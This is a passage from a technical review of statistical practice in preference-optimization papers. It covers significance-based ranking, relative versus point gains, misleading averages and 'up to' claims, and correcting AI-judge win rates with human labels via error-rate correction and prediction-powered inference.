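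A better ranking treats methods as tied unless the difference between them is significant. A simple rule is to give each method a rank of 1 plus the number of methods that are significantly better. Seven methods make 21 pairs, so with a Bonferroni correction a difference must be at least 3.04 standard errors to count. Taking the standard errors from the published intervals and treating the win rates as independent gives these ranks:

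| Loss | Summaries | Rank | Dialogue | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3% | 1 | 47.9% | 1 |
| Hinge loss | 67.2% | 1 | 42.1% | 3 |
| Listwise DPO | 67.1% | 1 | 43.3% | 2 |
| Pairwise DPO | 67.1% | 1 | 44.8% | 2 |
| Softmax | 58.6% | 5 | 28.9% | 5 |
| Pointwise, cross-entropy | 49.3% | 6 | 25.7% | 6 |
| Pointwise, squared error | 39.9% | 7 | 22.0% | 7 |

On summaries, LiPO-λ leads the hinge loss by 1.1 points, which is only 1.4 standard errors, so the top four methods tie. On dialogue, it leads pairwise DPO by 3.1 points, or 4.3 standard errors, and is alone in first place. The ranks would be the same if the methods' scores had a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier estimates for paired comparisons. The intervals don't include variation between training seeds.

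Two methods that tie may still differ in quality, because a tie only means that the data don't show a significant difference. Two methods can also tie with a third but differ significantly from each other. On dialogue, listwise DPO ties with both pairwise DPO and the hinge loss, but pairwise DPO is significantly better than the hinge loss. A table can show this by giving each method one or more letters, so that tied methods share a letter. Pairwise DPO would get "b", listwise DPO "bc" and the hinge loss "c".

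## Averaged relative gains and "up to" claims

Even when a ranking is sound, readers still want to know how much better the winning method is. Papers usually give one figure in the abstract, chosen from several possible ones. A paper could correctly report SimPO's length-controlled lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 as 5 points, 20%, 23% or "up to 42%".

### Points and per cent

If a rival method scores *a* and a new method scores *b*, the gain in points is *b* − *a* and the relative gain is (*b* − *a*)/*a*. The table gives both for the four setups of Meng and colleagues, using length-controlled win rates as the scores. The last column shows the relative fall in the loss rate (100 minus the score).

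| Set-up | DPO | SimPO | Gain in points | Relative gain | Fall in losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-Base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 6.4 | 42% | 7.5% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 5.3 | 20% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 3.8 | 21% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 4.4 | 11% | 7.4% |

The largest gain in points is less than twice the smallest, but the largest relative gain is nearly four times the smallest. Most of this extra spread comes from differences in DPO's starting score. Llama-3-Base has a smaller gain in points than Llama-3-Instruct, yet its relative gain is almost twice as large. Counting losses instead of wins removes most of the contrast. SimPO reduces losses by about the same percentage on Mistral-Base as on Llama-3-Instruct.

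A weak result for the rival method, perhaps from poor tuning, inflates the relative gain twice, because lowering *a* both increases *b* − *a* and reduces the number it is divided by. For Mistral-Instruct, *ξ-DPO* reports a DPO score of 20.3, compared with 26.8 in the table above. Its SimPO score is also slightly lower than in the table, at 30.2, but SimPO's relative gain over DPO is 49% instead of 20%.

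### Four ways to average

With *n* set-ups, there are at least four ways to summarize the gains:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{mean gain in points}&=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(b_i-a_i)\\
\text{mean of relative gains}&=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{b_i-a_i}{a_i}\\
\text{relative gain of the means}&=\frac{\sum_i b_i-\sum_i a_i}{\sum_i a_i}\\
\text{geometric mean gain}&=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{b_i}{a_i}\Big)^{1/n}-1
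\end{aligned}$$

For SimPO against DPO, these come to 5.0 points, 23.5%, 19.8% and 23.0%.

The second and third figures differ because they weight the set-ups differently. The mean of relative gains weights each set-up at 25%. The relative gain of the means is also an average of the four relative gains, but it weights each one by DPO's score in that set-up. Llama-3-Instruct, with the smallest relative gain, gets a weight of 40%, and Mistral-Base, with the largest, gets 15%.

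The mean of relative gains therefore depends heavily on set-ups with low scores. Without Mistral-Base, it would fall from 23.5% to 17.2%, while the mean gain in points would fall only from 5.0 to 4.5.

### The problem with averaging ratios

Averaging relative gains across benchmarks can make each of two methods appear better than the other. Suppose method X scores 10% on one benchmark and 40% on another, while method Y scores 20% on both. Relative to X, Y gains 100% on the first benchmark and loses 50% on the second, for an average gain of 25%. Relative to Y, X loses 50% on the first and gains 100% on the second, so its average gain is also 25%.

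Computer engineers met this problem when they compared machines by running time. In an example from the textbook passage *Choosing the Right Mean*, averaging the ratios makes computer A 5.05 times as fast as B if A is the reference machine, and B 5.05 times as fast as A if B is. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, argued that the arithmetic mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions, and recommended the geometric mean instead. Swapping the two machines inverts every ratio and also their geometric mean, so the order can't depend on the reference. For X and Y, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their geometric mean is 1, which is a tie.

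Critics objected that the geometric mean isn't proportional to the total time a computer takes. If two programs take 1 and 1,000 seconds on machine A and 10 and 100 seconds on machine B, the arithmetic mean of the ratios is 5.05 whichever machine is the baseline. The machines are equal by the geometric mean, although B finishes both programs in 110 seconds and A takes 1,001. Some critics preferred arithmetic or harmonic means with suitable weights.

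For win rates, the critics seem to have the better argument. If both benchmarks have the same number of prompts, X wins 25% of all comparisons and Y wins 20%, so calling them tied is misleading. The mean gain in points and the relative gain of the means both reflect the total number of wins. For SimPO, the arithmetic and geometric means are close (23.5% and 23.0%) because no ratio is extreme.

### The largest of several gains

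An "up to" claim reports the best case instead of an average. The abstract of *SimPO* claims leads of "up to 6.4 points" on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard. The first comes from Mistral-Base and the second from Llama-3-Base, so no single model achieved both. Llama-3-Base had the smallest of the four leads on AlpacaEval 2. The four leads on Arena-Hard were 6.2, 4.7, 7.5 and 1.2 points, an average of 4.9.

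Luck inflates the largest gain, just as it inflates the best of several runs. If SimPO's true lead on AlpacaEval 2 were 5.0 points in all four setups, and each measurement had an independent standard error of 1.4 points, the largest of the four measured leads would average 6.4 points.

Meng and colleagues could have made bolder claims from the same table, where the largest lead in raw win rate is 9.9 points and the largest relative gain is 66%. More usefully, their main text also reports that SimPO beats the best rival in each set-up by 3.6 to 4.8 points on the length-controlled rate. This range includes the smallest lead as well as the largest, and it doesn't depend on DPO being the strongest rival.

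*ξ-DPO* singles out one result without the words "up to". Its method replaces SimPO's beta and gamma with a single target margin, calculated from the training data and the initial model. The paper reports a 12.0% relative improvement in win rate over AlphaDPO on Mistral-Instruct. These are all eight comparisons with AlphaDPO on AlpacaEval 2:

| Set-up | Length-controlled, points | Length-controlled, relative | Raw, points | Raw, relative |
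| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 0.5 | 1.1% | 1.0 | 2.6% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.9 | 2.8% | 3.9 | 12.0% |
| Llama-3-Instruct v0.2 | −1.2 | −2.0% | −0.6 | −1.2% |
| Gemma-2-Instruct | 2.0 | 2.7% | 1.4 | 2.1% |
| Average | 0.6 | 1.1% | 1.4 | 3.9% |

The 12.0% gain is in raw win rate, from 32.6 to 36.5, and is more than four times the next largest relative gain. Most of it disappears with length control, so longer responses probably account for much of it. The paper does acknowledge the loss to AlphaDPO on Llama-3-Instruct v0.2.

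ξ-DPO's advantage over SimPO is more consistent, at 1.9 to 3.3 points on the length-controlled rate across all four set-ups. Although these numbers are smaller, they are better evidence for the method than the 12.0%.

### Recomputing an average improvement

An average can be hard to interpret if a paper doesn't give its formula. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a small model on part of a human-labelled dataset and used it to label the remaining preference pairs. Their method, CW-PO, gives more weight to pairs on which the small model is confident. They compared it with training on human labels for the same pairs and with an earlier method that uses a small model's labels without weighting them.

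Afzali and colleagues report that CW-PO improves the win rate by 4.7% on average over the best alternative. They don't say whether this is a gain in percentage points or a relative gain, or how they chose the best alternative. The underlying table has 18 comparisons, covering two large models, three datasets and three losses, including rDPO, a variant of DPO designed for noisy labels. GPT-4 judged each trained model against its SFT model.

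One calculation reproduces the 4.7%. It averages the three datasets for each model and loss, takes the alternative with the higher average, and computes the relative gain over it:

| Model and loss | Better alternative | Its average | CW-PO's average | Gain in points | Relative gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-13B, DPO | Small model's labels | 54.03 | 56.33 | 2.3 | 4.3% |
| OPT-13B, IPO | Human labels | 55.10 | 57.63 | 2.5 | 4.6% |
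| OPT-13B, rDPO | Human labels | 52.77 | 58.50 | 5.7 | 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DPO | Small model's labels | 80.67 | 83.13 | 2.5 | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, IPO | Human labels | 81.37 | 83.57 | 2.2 | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rDPO | Small model's labels | 82.00 | 84.37 | 2.4 | 2.9% |
| Mean | | | | 2.9 | 4.7% |

The 4.7% is therefore almost certainly a mean of relative gains. The improvement is 2.9 points, so a reader who took "4.7%" to mean points would overestimate it by more than half.

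The mean gain depends on how the alternative is chosen. Comparing CW-PO with the better alternative in each of the 18 comparisons lowers the mean gain to 2.7 points. Always using human labels, the alternative with the higher overall average, raises it to about 4.3 points. The first method is a fairly strict test, since any luck in the selection favors the alternative.

Afzali and colleagues' main results use a different measure, the share of prompts on which a reward model scores the trained model's response above the SFT model's. They report average improvements of 5.2% over the small model's unweighted labels and 5% over human labels. In points, the improvements are 3.4 and 3.3. The reported percentages are closest to the relative gain of the means, which is 5.1% and 5.0%, while the mean of relative gains would be 5.5% and 5.2%, so the paper may have used two formulas under the same description.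 Another table labels its differences "relative change" but gives them in points. It marks a rise from 69.2 to 72.9 as +3.7, when the relative change is 5.3%.

### Losses, noise and weights

CW-PO does worse than the better alternative in five of the 18 win-rate comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.9 points. Readers can't see this from the average of 4.7% or from the six averages in the table above, which are all positive. For example, when OPT-13B is trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts, its win rate is 55.7% with human labels and 52.8% with CW-PO.

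Averaging over judges can hide disagreement too. Li and Xu's two judges ranked SimPO and the researchers' own method in opposite orders, but averaging the two scores would put the methods almost level, at 56.4 for SimPO and 56.1 for the other.

A simple average also gives noisy and precise results the same weight. This is a bigger problem for relative gains, because an error in a small denominator changes the percentage a lot. SimPO's 42% relative gain on Mistral-Base has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, using Meng and colleagues' standard errors and assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores. On Llama-3-Instruct, if both models' scores had standard errors of 1.4 points, the 11% gain would have a standard error of only about 4 percentage points. The less certain percentage therefore contributes more to the average.

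Error margins printed beside an average can also mislead. Afzali and colleagues trained each model once, then split the test prompts into three parts and reported the standard deviation between the parts, which ranges from 0.28 to 5.33 points. But for averages over datasets, the printed figure matches the standard deviation between the datasets. Qwen2.5-14B trained with DPO on human labels averages 73.5 ± 7.03, and the margin is that wide mainly because the model scores about 64 on Reddit summaries and nearly 80 on dialogue. The 7.03 is therefore a poor measure of how precise the average is. The differences between the three parts suggest a standard error of only about 0.9 points, so a reader who took 7.03 as the error margin would wrongly dismiss CW-PO's lead of 2.6.

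Weighting the datasets equally is a choice. Two of the three datasets in these averages are about chat and one is about summaries, a mix that may not match any developer's needs. Adding another chat dataset would change the average even though the methods stayed the same.

### When relative gains are useful

Relative gains have a real advantage when scores are low, because even a large improvement then adds few points, as it does against a very strong comparison model. The table shows the effect of multiplying the odds of winning by 1.5:

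| Starting win rate | New win rate | Gain in points | Relative gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 7.3% | 2.3 | 46% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 10.0 | 20% |
| 90% | 93.1% | 3.1 | 3% |

From a starting score of 5%, the gain in points looks small, while the relative gain is close to the 50% increase in the odds. From 90%, both gains look small. When set-ups start from very different scores, the change in the odds is probably the fairest comparison, provided the Bradley-Terry model fits. SimPO's odds of beating GPT-4 Turbo are higher than DPO's by 54% on Mistral-Base, 29% on Mistral-Instruct, 27% on Llama-3-Base and 20% on Llama-3-Instruct. Mistral-Base still seems to have the largest improvement, but its lead over Llama-3-Instruct is smaller than their relative gains of 42% and 11% suggest.

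Relative gains also let researchers combine measures with different units, such as running time and memory use. But they need a scale with a meaningful zero. MT-Bench grades run from 1 to 10, so a rise from 5.9 to 6.0 is a gain of 1.7%. If the same grades were shifted to run from 0 to 9, that rise would be from 4.9 to 5.0, a gain of 2.0%.

*Prompt2Skill* (Ni, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from outside preference optimization, shows how to report relative gains clearly. It describes a system that writes instructions for a language model to use on a particular kind of task. Across 19 combinations of model and benchmark, the paper reports average relative improvements of 36.1% over prompting the model directly and 83.0% over published instructions. An appendix gives the formula, states that these are not gains in percentage points, and warns that combinations with low starting scores can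 have a large effect on the average.

On a reading test, the smallest model scored 0.048 with the published instructions and 0.492 with the new ones, a relative gain of 925%. Excluding this result lowers the average gain over the published instructions from 83.0% to 36.2%. Over all 19 combinations, the geometric mean gain is about 43% and the median is 29%. In the comparison with direct prompting, a rise from 0.044 to 0.079 on spreadsheet tasks counts for more than a rise from 0.525 to 0.861 on competition mathematics, because the relative gain is larger. The new instructions lowered the score in four of the 19 combinations.

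Readers can work this out because Ni and colleagues report every score and the formula. The abstract is less clear because it presents the mean gain in points over direct prompting as an average improvement of "10.8%", while the conclusion gives 36.1% for the same comparison.

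## Combining AI judges with human raters

Most of the win rates in the earlier sections come from AI judges alone. In papers that also use human raters, the AI judge usually scores everything, people score a small part, and the researchers report how often the two agree. If agreement is high, they treat the judge's win rates as a substitute for human ones. Because they use the human labels only as a check, the judge's errors stay in the reported win rate. Researchers can use the same labels to estimate those errors and correct for them.

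### The human study in the DPO paper

Rafailov and colleagues used this design for their Reddit summaries. GPT-4 and human volunteers compared three kinds of summaries with those sampled from PPO at temperature 0. GPT-4 was given two prompts. The simple prompt asked which summary better covered the post's most important points. The concise prompt also asked for a summary without irrelevant details, because with the simple prompt GPT-4 favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

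| | DPO, temperature 0.25 | SFT, temperature 0.25 | PPO, temperature 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human judgments | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4, concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Agreement with people, simple prompt | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement with people, concise prompt | 67% | 79% | 85% |
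| Agreement between two people | 65% | – | 87% |

When GPT-4 is the judge, PPO beats DPO with the simple prompt but loses to it with the concise one. The volunteers' survey used the same question as the simple prompt, but the volunteers favored DPO. Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were closer to the human ones. That was sensible, but it means the human judgments can't also serve as an independent test of the concise prompt.

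The human result is also less certain than it would be if all 272 judgments were independent. In that case, the 95% interval for DPO's 58% would run from about 52% to 64%. But the judgments cover only about 150 pairs of summaries, most of them judged by two people. If the second person always repeated the first one's choice, the interval would run from 50.1% to 65.9%. The actual interval lies between these two. Two raters agreed on 65% of pairs, compared with the 51% expected by chance, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 and an interval from 51% to 65%.

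Each volunteer judged 25 pairs, so the 58% comes from the judgments of only about eleven people. Most were Stanford students with a technical background, whose taste in summaries may not be typical. The 58% also comes from running the two methods at different temperatures.

Rafailov and colleagues consider GPT-4 a reasonable stand-in for people because it agrees with them about as often as they agree with each other. But a judge can agree with people often without judging well. People preferred PPO's temperature-0 summary to its temperature-1 summary 83% of the time, so a judge that always picked the temperature-0 summary without reading either would agree with them just as often. GPT-4 agreed with them only slightly more often, 85% or 86% of the time.

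A judge that agrees with human raters more often can still give a less accurate win rate, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In comparisons of DPO with PPO, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters more often with the simple prompt than with the concise one, but its win rate missed theirs by 11 points instead of 4. With the concise prompt, GPT-4 sided with PPO against the human rater in about 18.5% of judgments and with DPO against the rater in 14.5%. With the simple prompt, the figures were 20.5% and 9.5%, so GPT-4 made fewer errors overall, but more of them favored PPO.

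### Sensitivity and specificity

Two numbers describe these errors. Sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of cases in which the judge prefers a method's response when people do. Specificity, *q*₀, is the share in which the judge prefers the opponent's response when people do. If people prefer the method's response with probability θ, the judge's win rate will on average be

$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

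The first term counts the wins that the judge recognizes and the second the losses that it mistakes for wins.

Suppose methods A and B are equally good, and people prefer each to the comparison model exactly half the time. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.70 on A's responses, and a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.80 on B's.

| | True win rate | Agreement with people | Judge's win rate |
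| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method A | 50% | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| Method B | 50% | 77.5% | 47.5% |

The judge puts A ahead by 7.5 points. This lead is false, but the agreement figures don't reveal that because they are similar for A and B and, if anything, slightly better for B. With 805 prompts, the lead is about 3 standard errors even without pairing, and adding prompts would make it look even more certain.

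An AI judge can reverse the order of two methods if its error rates differ between them. If its sensitivity and specificity are the same on both, the formula multiplies the true difference by *J* = *q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1, so with a *J* of 0.5 a true lead of 6 points would shrink to 3 without changing sign.

They do seem to differ in practice. The win rates and agreement figures in the DPO paper are enough to work out GPT-4's error rates with the concise prompt, assuming they all refer to the same pairs:

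| Summaries compared with PPO at temperature 0 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| SFT | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| PPO at temperature 1 | 0.41 | 0.94 |

One likely reason is that the pairs differ in difficulty. When people prefer a summary from the weaker model, the two summaries are often close in quality, so the judge can easily prefer the other one. Whatever the reason, GPT-4 gave the SFT model a win rate of 32%, which is 11 points, or about 2.7 standard errors, below the human figure. By the human figures alone, PPO's advantage over the SFT model isn't statistically significant.

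*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with real votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o-mini's specificity in judging Claude Opus 4 was 0.74 against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.50 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.44 against Qwen3-235B. Each estimate rests on only 20 to 30 votes, so chance accounts for some of the spread. At these estimated error rates, the judge would give Claude a win rate of about 62% against Qwen3, although people preferred Claude only 45% of the time.

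### Correcting with the judge's error rates

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen developed in 1978 for medical screening tests. It solves the formula above for the true win rate:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p-(1-\hat q_0)}{\hat J}$$

For method A this gives (0.55 − 0.30) / 0.50, and for method B (0.475 − 0.20) / 0.55, both of which are 50%.

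Researchers have to estimate the error rates from a human calibration set, a sample that both people and the judge have scored. Suppose a judge compares a new method directly with DPO on 805 prompts, and people also judge 200 of the pairs, chosen at random:

| | Judge prefers new method | Judge prefers DPO | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People prefer new method | 82 | 22 | 104 |
| People prefer DPO | 32 | 64 | 96 |
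| Total | 114 | 86 | 200 |

The judge's sensitivity is 82/104, or 0.79, and its specificity is 64/96, or 0.67. On the other 605 prompts, the judge prefers the new method 56.0% of the time. Corrected for the judge's errors, the new method's win rate is (0.560 − 0.333) / 0.455, or 49.9%.

The price is a much larger error margin. With *n* judge-only prompts, *m*₁ calibration pairs in which people prefer the new method and *m*₀ in which they don't, the variance is approximately

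$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\theta^2\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

In the example, the standard error is 8.2 points. The 200 human labels alone would give a win rate of 52.0% with a standard error of 3.5 points, so using the judge made the estimate less precise. The main problem is dividing by *J*. A judge that is right 73% of the time has a *J* of only about 0.46, and dividing by that more than doubles every error in the numerator.

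Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than using the same labels in a purely human evaluation. For a true win rate of 50%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity has to be right at least 85% of the time to meet this condition, even with unlimited judge verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 mini met it.

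The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the calibration set as in the test, but the true win rate can differ. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, the true win rate was 50% in the test while it varied from 25% to 75% in the calibration set, and this correction stayed unbiased where the alternatives didn't. A laboratory could therefore label one calibration set and reuse it for later tests.

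Using error rates from one training method to correct results for another is risky, however. Correcting method B's 47.5% with the error rates for method A would give 35%, and the false gap would grow from 7.5 points to 15. In the DPO study, correcting the SFT model's 32% with GPT-4's error rates on the DPO pairs would give a negative win rate.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem on exam questions, where an answer key shows which responses are right. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower than Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened the gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. The judges could barely tell Gemma 3 12B's right answers from its wrong ones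 (*J* was 0.09 and 0.18) but did better on Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53).

On mathematics, the two models were practically tied, and neither judge's error rates differed significantly between the models. Yet both judges gave Qwen a significant lead of about 4 points, and the shared correction increased it to 8.9 points for one judge and 5.7 for the other. A small, undetected difference in error rates can make one method appear better when two methods are close, as they often are in papers on preference optimization.

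### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the average error directly, without estimating sensitivity and specificity. It takes the judge's win rate on the unlabelled prompts and subtracts the amount by which the judge overrated the method on the labelled ones:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{PPI}}=\hat p-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j-Y_j)$$

For labelled pair *j*, *Y* is 1 if people prefer the new method and 0 otherwise, and *Ŷ* is the judge's verdict on the same scale. In the example, the judge prefers the new method on 57% of the labelled prompts and people prefer it on 52%, a difference of 5 points. The corrected win rate is therefore 56.0 − 5.0, or 51.0%.

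Its standard error is 4.2 points, still worse than the human labels alone. The judge and the raters disagree on 54 of the 200 pairs, so the correction itself is noisy. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge only as much weight as its accuracy justifies:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{PPI++}}=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\hat p-\hat p_{\mathrm{cal}})$$

This estimator starts from the human win rate *Ȳ* and adds λ times the difference between the judge's win rates on the unlabelled and labelled prompts. Setting λ to 0 leaves only the human win rate, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. The λ that minimizes the variance depends on how closely the judge's verdicts correlate with the human ones, and is about 0.35 in the example.

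| Method | Win rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone, 805 prompts | 56.3% | 1.7 | 52.8 to 59.7 |
| People alone, 200 prompts | 52.0% | 3.5 | 45.1 to 58.9 |
| Error-rate correction | 49.9% | 8.2 | 33.8 to 65.9 |
| PPI | 51.0% | 4.2 | 42.8 to 59.2 |
| PPI++ | 51.7% | 3.2 | 45.3 to 58.0 |

A paper that reported only the judge's result and its 73% agreement with people would claim a highly significant win over DPO. None of the estimates that use the human labels supports that claim. PPI++ is the most precise of these estimates, but adding the judge's 805 verdicts to the human labels reduced the standard error only from 3.5 to 3.2 points.

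Chen and colleagues prove that PPI is at least as precise as the error-rate correction in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard method can be for win-or-lose verdicts. The error-rate correction loses useful information because it uses the human labels to estimate how the judge errs but leaves out how often people preferred the new method.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) requires the labelled prompts to be a random sample of the test prompts, but it assumes nothing about how or why the judge errs. Researchers who label only the difficult pairs, or reuse labels from an older model, can't rely on PPI to correct for the judge's errors. In a paper that compares training methods, random sampling is usually easier to achieve than equal judge accuracy on every method, because the researchers already have all the responses and can draw the sample at random,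 but they can't make the judge equally accurate.

Each method needs its own labels, though. At 200 labels per model, the ten models in one of Meng and colleagues' set-ups would need 2,000 labels. Another advantage of direct matches is that comparing two methods takes only one set of labels.

The judge also has to be accurate enough to improve on human votes alone. Chen and colleagues repeatedly drew 10% of the Chatbot Arena votes for calibration, about 41 to 49 votes at a time. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with the error-rate correction. The same number of human votes alone would give intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, seem to have added almost nothing. The judges' raw win rates were sometimes so biased that the intervals around them never contained the true value.

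### False positives at high agreement

Skipping the correction can be unsafe even when the judge and human raters agree very closely. Arawjo simulated comparisons in which the conditions did not differ but the judge was biased. On five-point ratings, the risk of a false positive was highest when the usual agreement measures were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers commonly call "almost perfect". It returned to the intended 5% only above 0.99. On continuous scores, the risk kept rising as the correlation between the judge and people increased.

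A likely explanation is that a judge's agreement with people depends mostly on how much random noise is in its ratings, while false positives come from bias toward one method. Suppose a judge matches the human ratings exactly, except that it adds 0.2 points to every response from one of two equally good methods. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the judge's correlation with people is still about 0.995. With 500 responses per method, the false difference is 3.2 standard errors. A noisier judge with the same bias would agree less with people but would also be less likely to produce a false positive.

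For win-or-lose verdicts, which most win rates use, higher agreement reduces the risk of false positives. Arawjo measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. At a kappa of 0.81, the false-positive rate was still about 37%. The exact figure depends on the biases in the simulation, so it isn't an estimate of the error rate in published papers.

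Arawjo also shows the problem with real data, 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Six judges from six providers graded each essay. On a random sample of 120 essays, their averaged grades had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with trained human raters, which is conventionally called "substantial agreement". A test on the judges' grades found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019), but the human grades for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). On average, the judges had overrated one topic by 0.15 points and underrated another by 0.06.

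With PPI, the p-value rose to 0.31. Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random choices of which essays people had graded, and the corrected tests reported a false finding in 3.7% of those runs. Tests using only the 120 human grades had the same rate.

Bias can also hide a real improvement. In another of Arawjo's examples, with simulated scores, new instructions improve an assistant's feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also make it shorter, and the judge gives longer feedback higher scores. The judge's scores show essentially no difference (−0.08 points), even though its agreement with people looked excellent, at 0.83. With fifteen human labels per condition, PPI estimated a gain of 1.43 points. This was a favorable case, since the correction changed the conclusion in only about 63% of repeated draws.

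### How many human labels are enough

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition and treats 15 as the minimum, because PPI can do worse than the human labels alone when there are very few. The benefit of adding a judge depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its scores and the human ones. With *m* labels among *N* prompts, PPI++ is worth about as much as

$$m_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{m}{1-\rho^2\,(1-m/N)}$$

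human labels. The example above has a ρ² of 0.21, so its 200 labels count as about 238. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and discarding the judge below 0.2. GPT-4's verdicts on the DPO and PPO summaries had a ρ² of only about 0.11 with individual raters, although a second human rater would have reached only 0.08.

Thirty human labels are enough to run the correction, but too few to detect a typical lead. Without a judge, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 9.1 points. Adding a judge with a ρ² of 0.4 on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts lowers it to 7.2. To detect a true win rate of 55% in a direct match with 80% power, researchers would need about 784 human labels without a judge. With a judge and 10,000 prompts, they would need about 486 if ρ² is 0.4 and 329 if it is 0.6. With only 805 prompts and a ρ² of 0.4, they would still need about 770, because too few prompts would be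 left unlabelled for the judge to help much.

A judge can also look perfect by chance when the sample is small. If it happens to match people on all 30 labelled pairs, PPI estimates its bias as zero and treats its verdicts as equivalent to human ones. Arawjo suggests adding two invented disagreements, one in each direction, so that the calculation allows for some error by the judge. Researchers should also refine the judge's prompt on separate data, since a prompt tuned to the labelled pairs will make the judge appear more accurate than it is.

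### The case for AI judges

The strongest argument for AI judges is that they save human labor. Comparing the ten models in one of the *SimPO* set-ups with GPT-4 Turbo takes 8,050 verdicts. If each volunteer gave 25 judgments, as in the DPO study, this would take 322 volunteers. Several experiments described earlier would be impossible with human raters, such as the one in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected 866,250 verdicts.

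Human labels are also noisy, which makes judges look worse than they are. If two raters agree only 65% of the time and their errors are independent, each matches their shared preference about 77% of the time. GPT-4's 67% agreement with individual raters then implies that it matched the shared preference about 81% of the time, slightly more often than a single rater did. The calculation assumes that all pairs are equally difficult and that GPT-4's errors are unrelated to the raters', so it probably overstates GPT-4's accuracy somewhat.

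AI judges are also more consistent across papers than human raters, because researchers can give the same open-weight model the same prompt, whereas each human study uses different raters and instructions.

The two open-weight judges that Mahadik and colleagues used ranked DPO settings almost identically except on the smallest model, perhaps because its responses were too similar in quality to tell apart. This is good evidence that the rankings don't depend on the quirks of one judge. But some of the settings differed widely in quality, and two judges could agree on those and still both be wrong about two methods a few points apart.

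### Why judges can agree and still be wrong

Mahadik and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't rule out biases that both judges share. In Fiedler's biology test, two judges from different companies picked the same wrong winner by nearly the same margin. Averaging more judges reduces the errors specific to each judge, but not the errors they share.

Several studies measure how much judges' errors overlap. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they are worth about as much as

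$$k_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would produce fewer than one such item in the whole test. However many judges the researchers added, the total could never exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6, unless the new ones made different mistakes.

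*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data for online shops, combined 21 judge configurations and found that they were worth about 2.6 independent votes, though the panel still beat every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from a different family helps more than adding another prompt.

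*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten AI judges of preference pairs provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, because they shared errors. In samples of 100 pairs, a test that counted every judge's vote as separate evidence gave a significant result 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once. Using different model families, prompt styles and training seeds didn't remove the shared errors.

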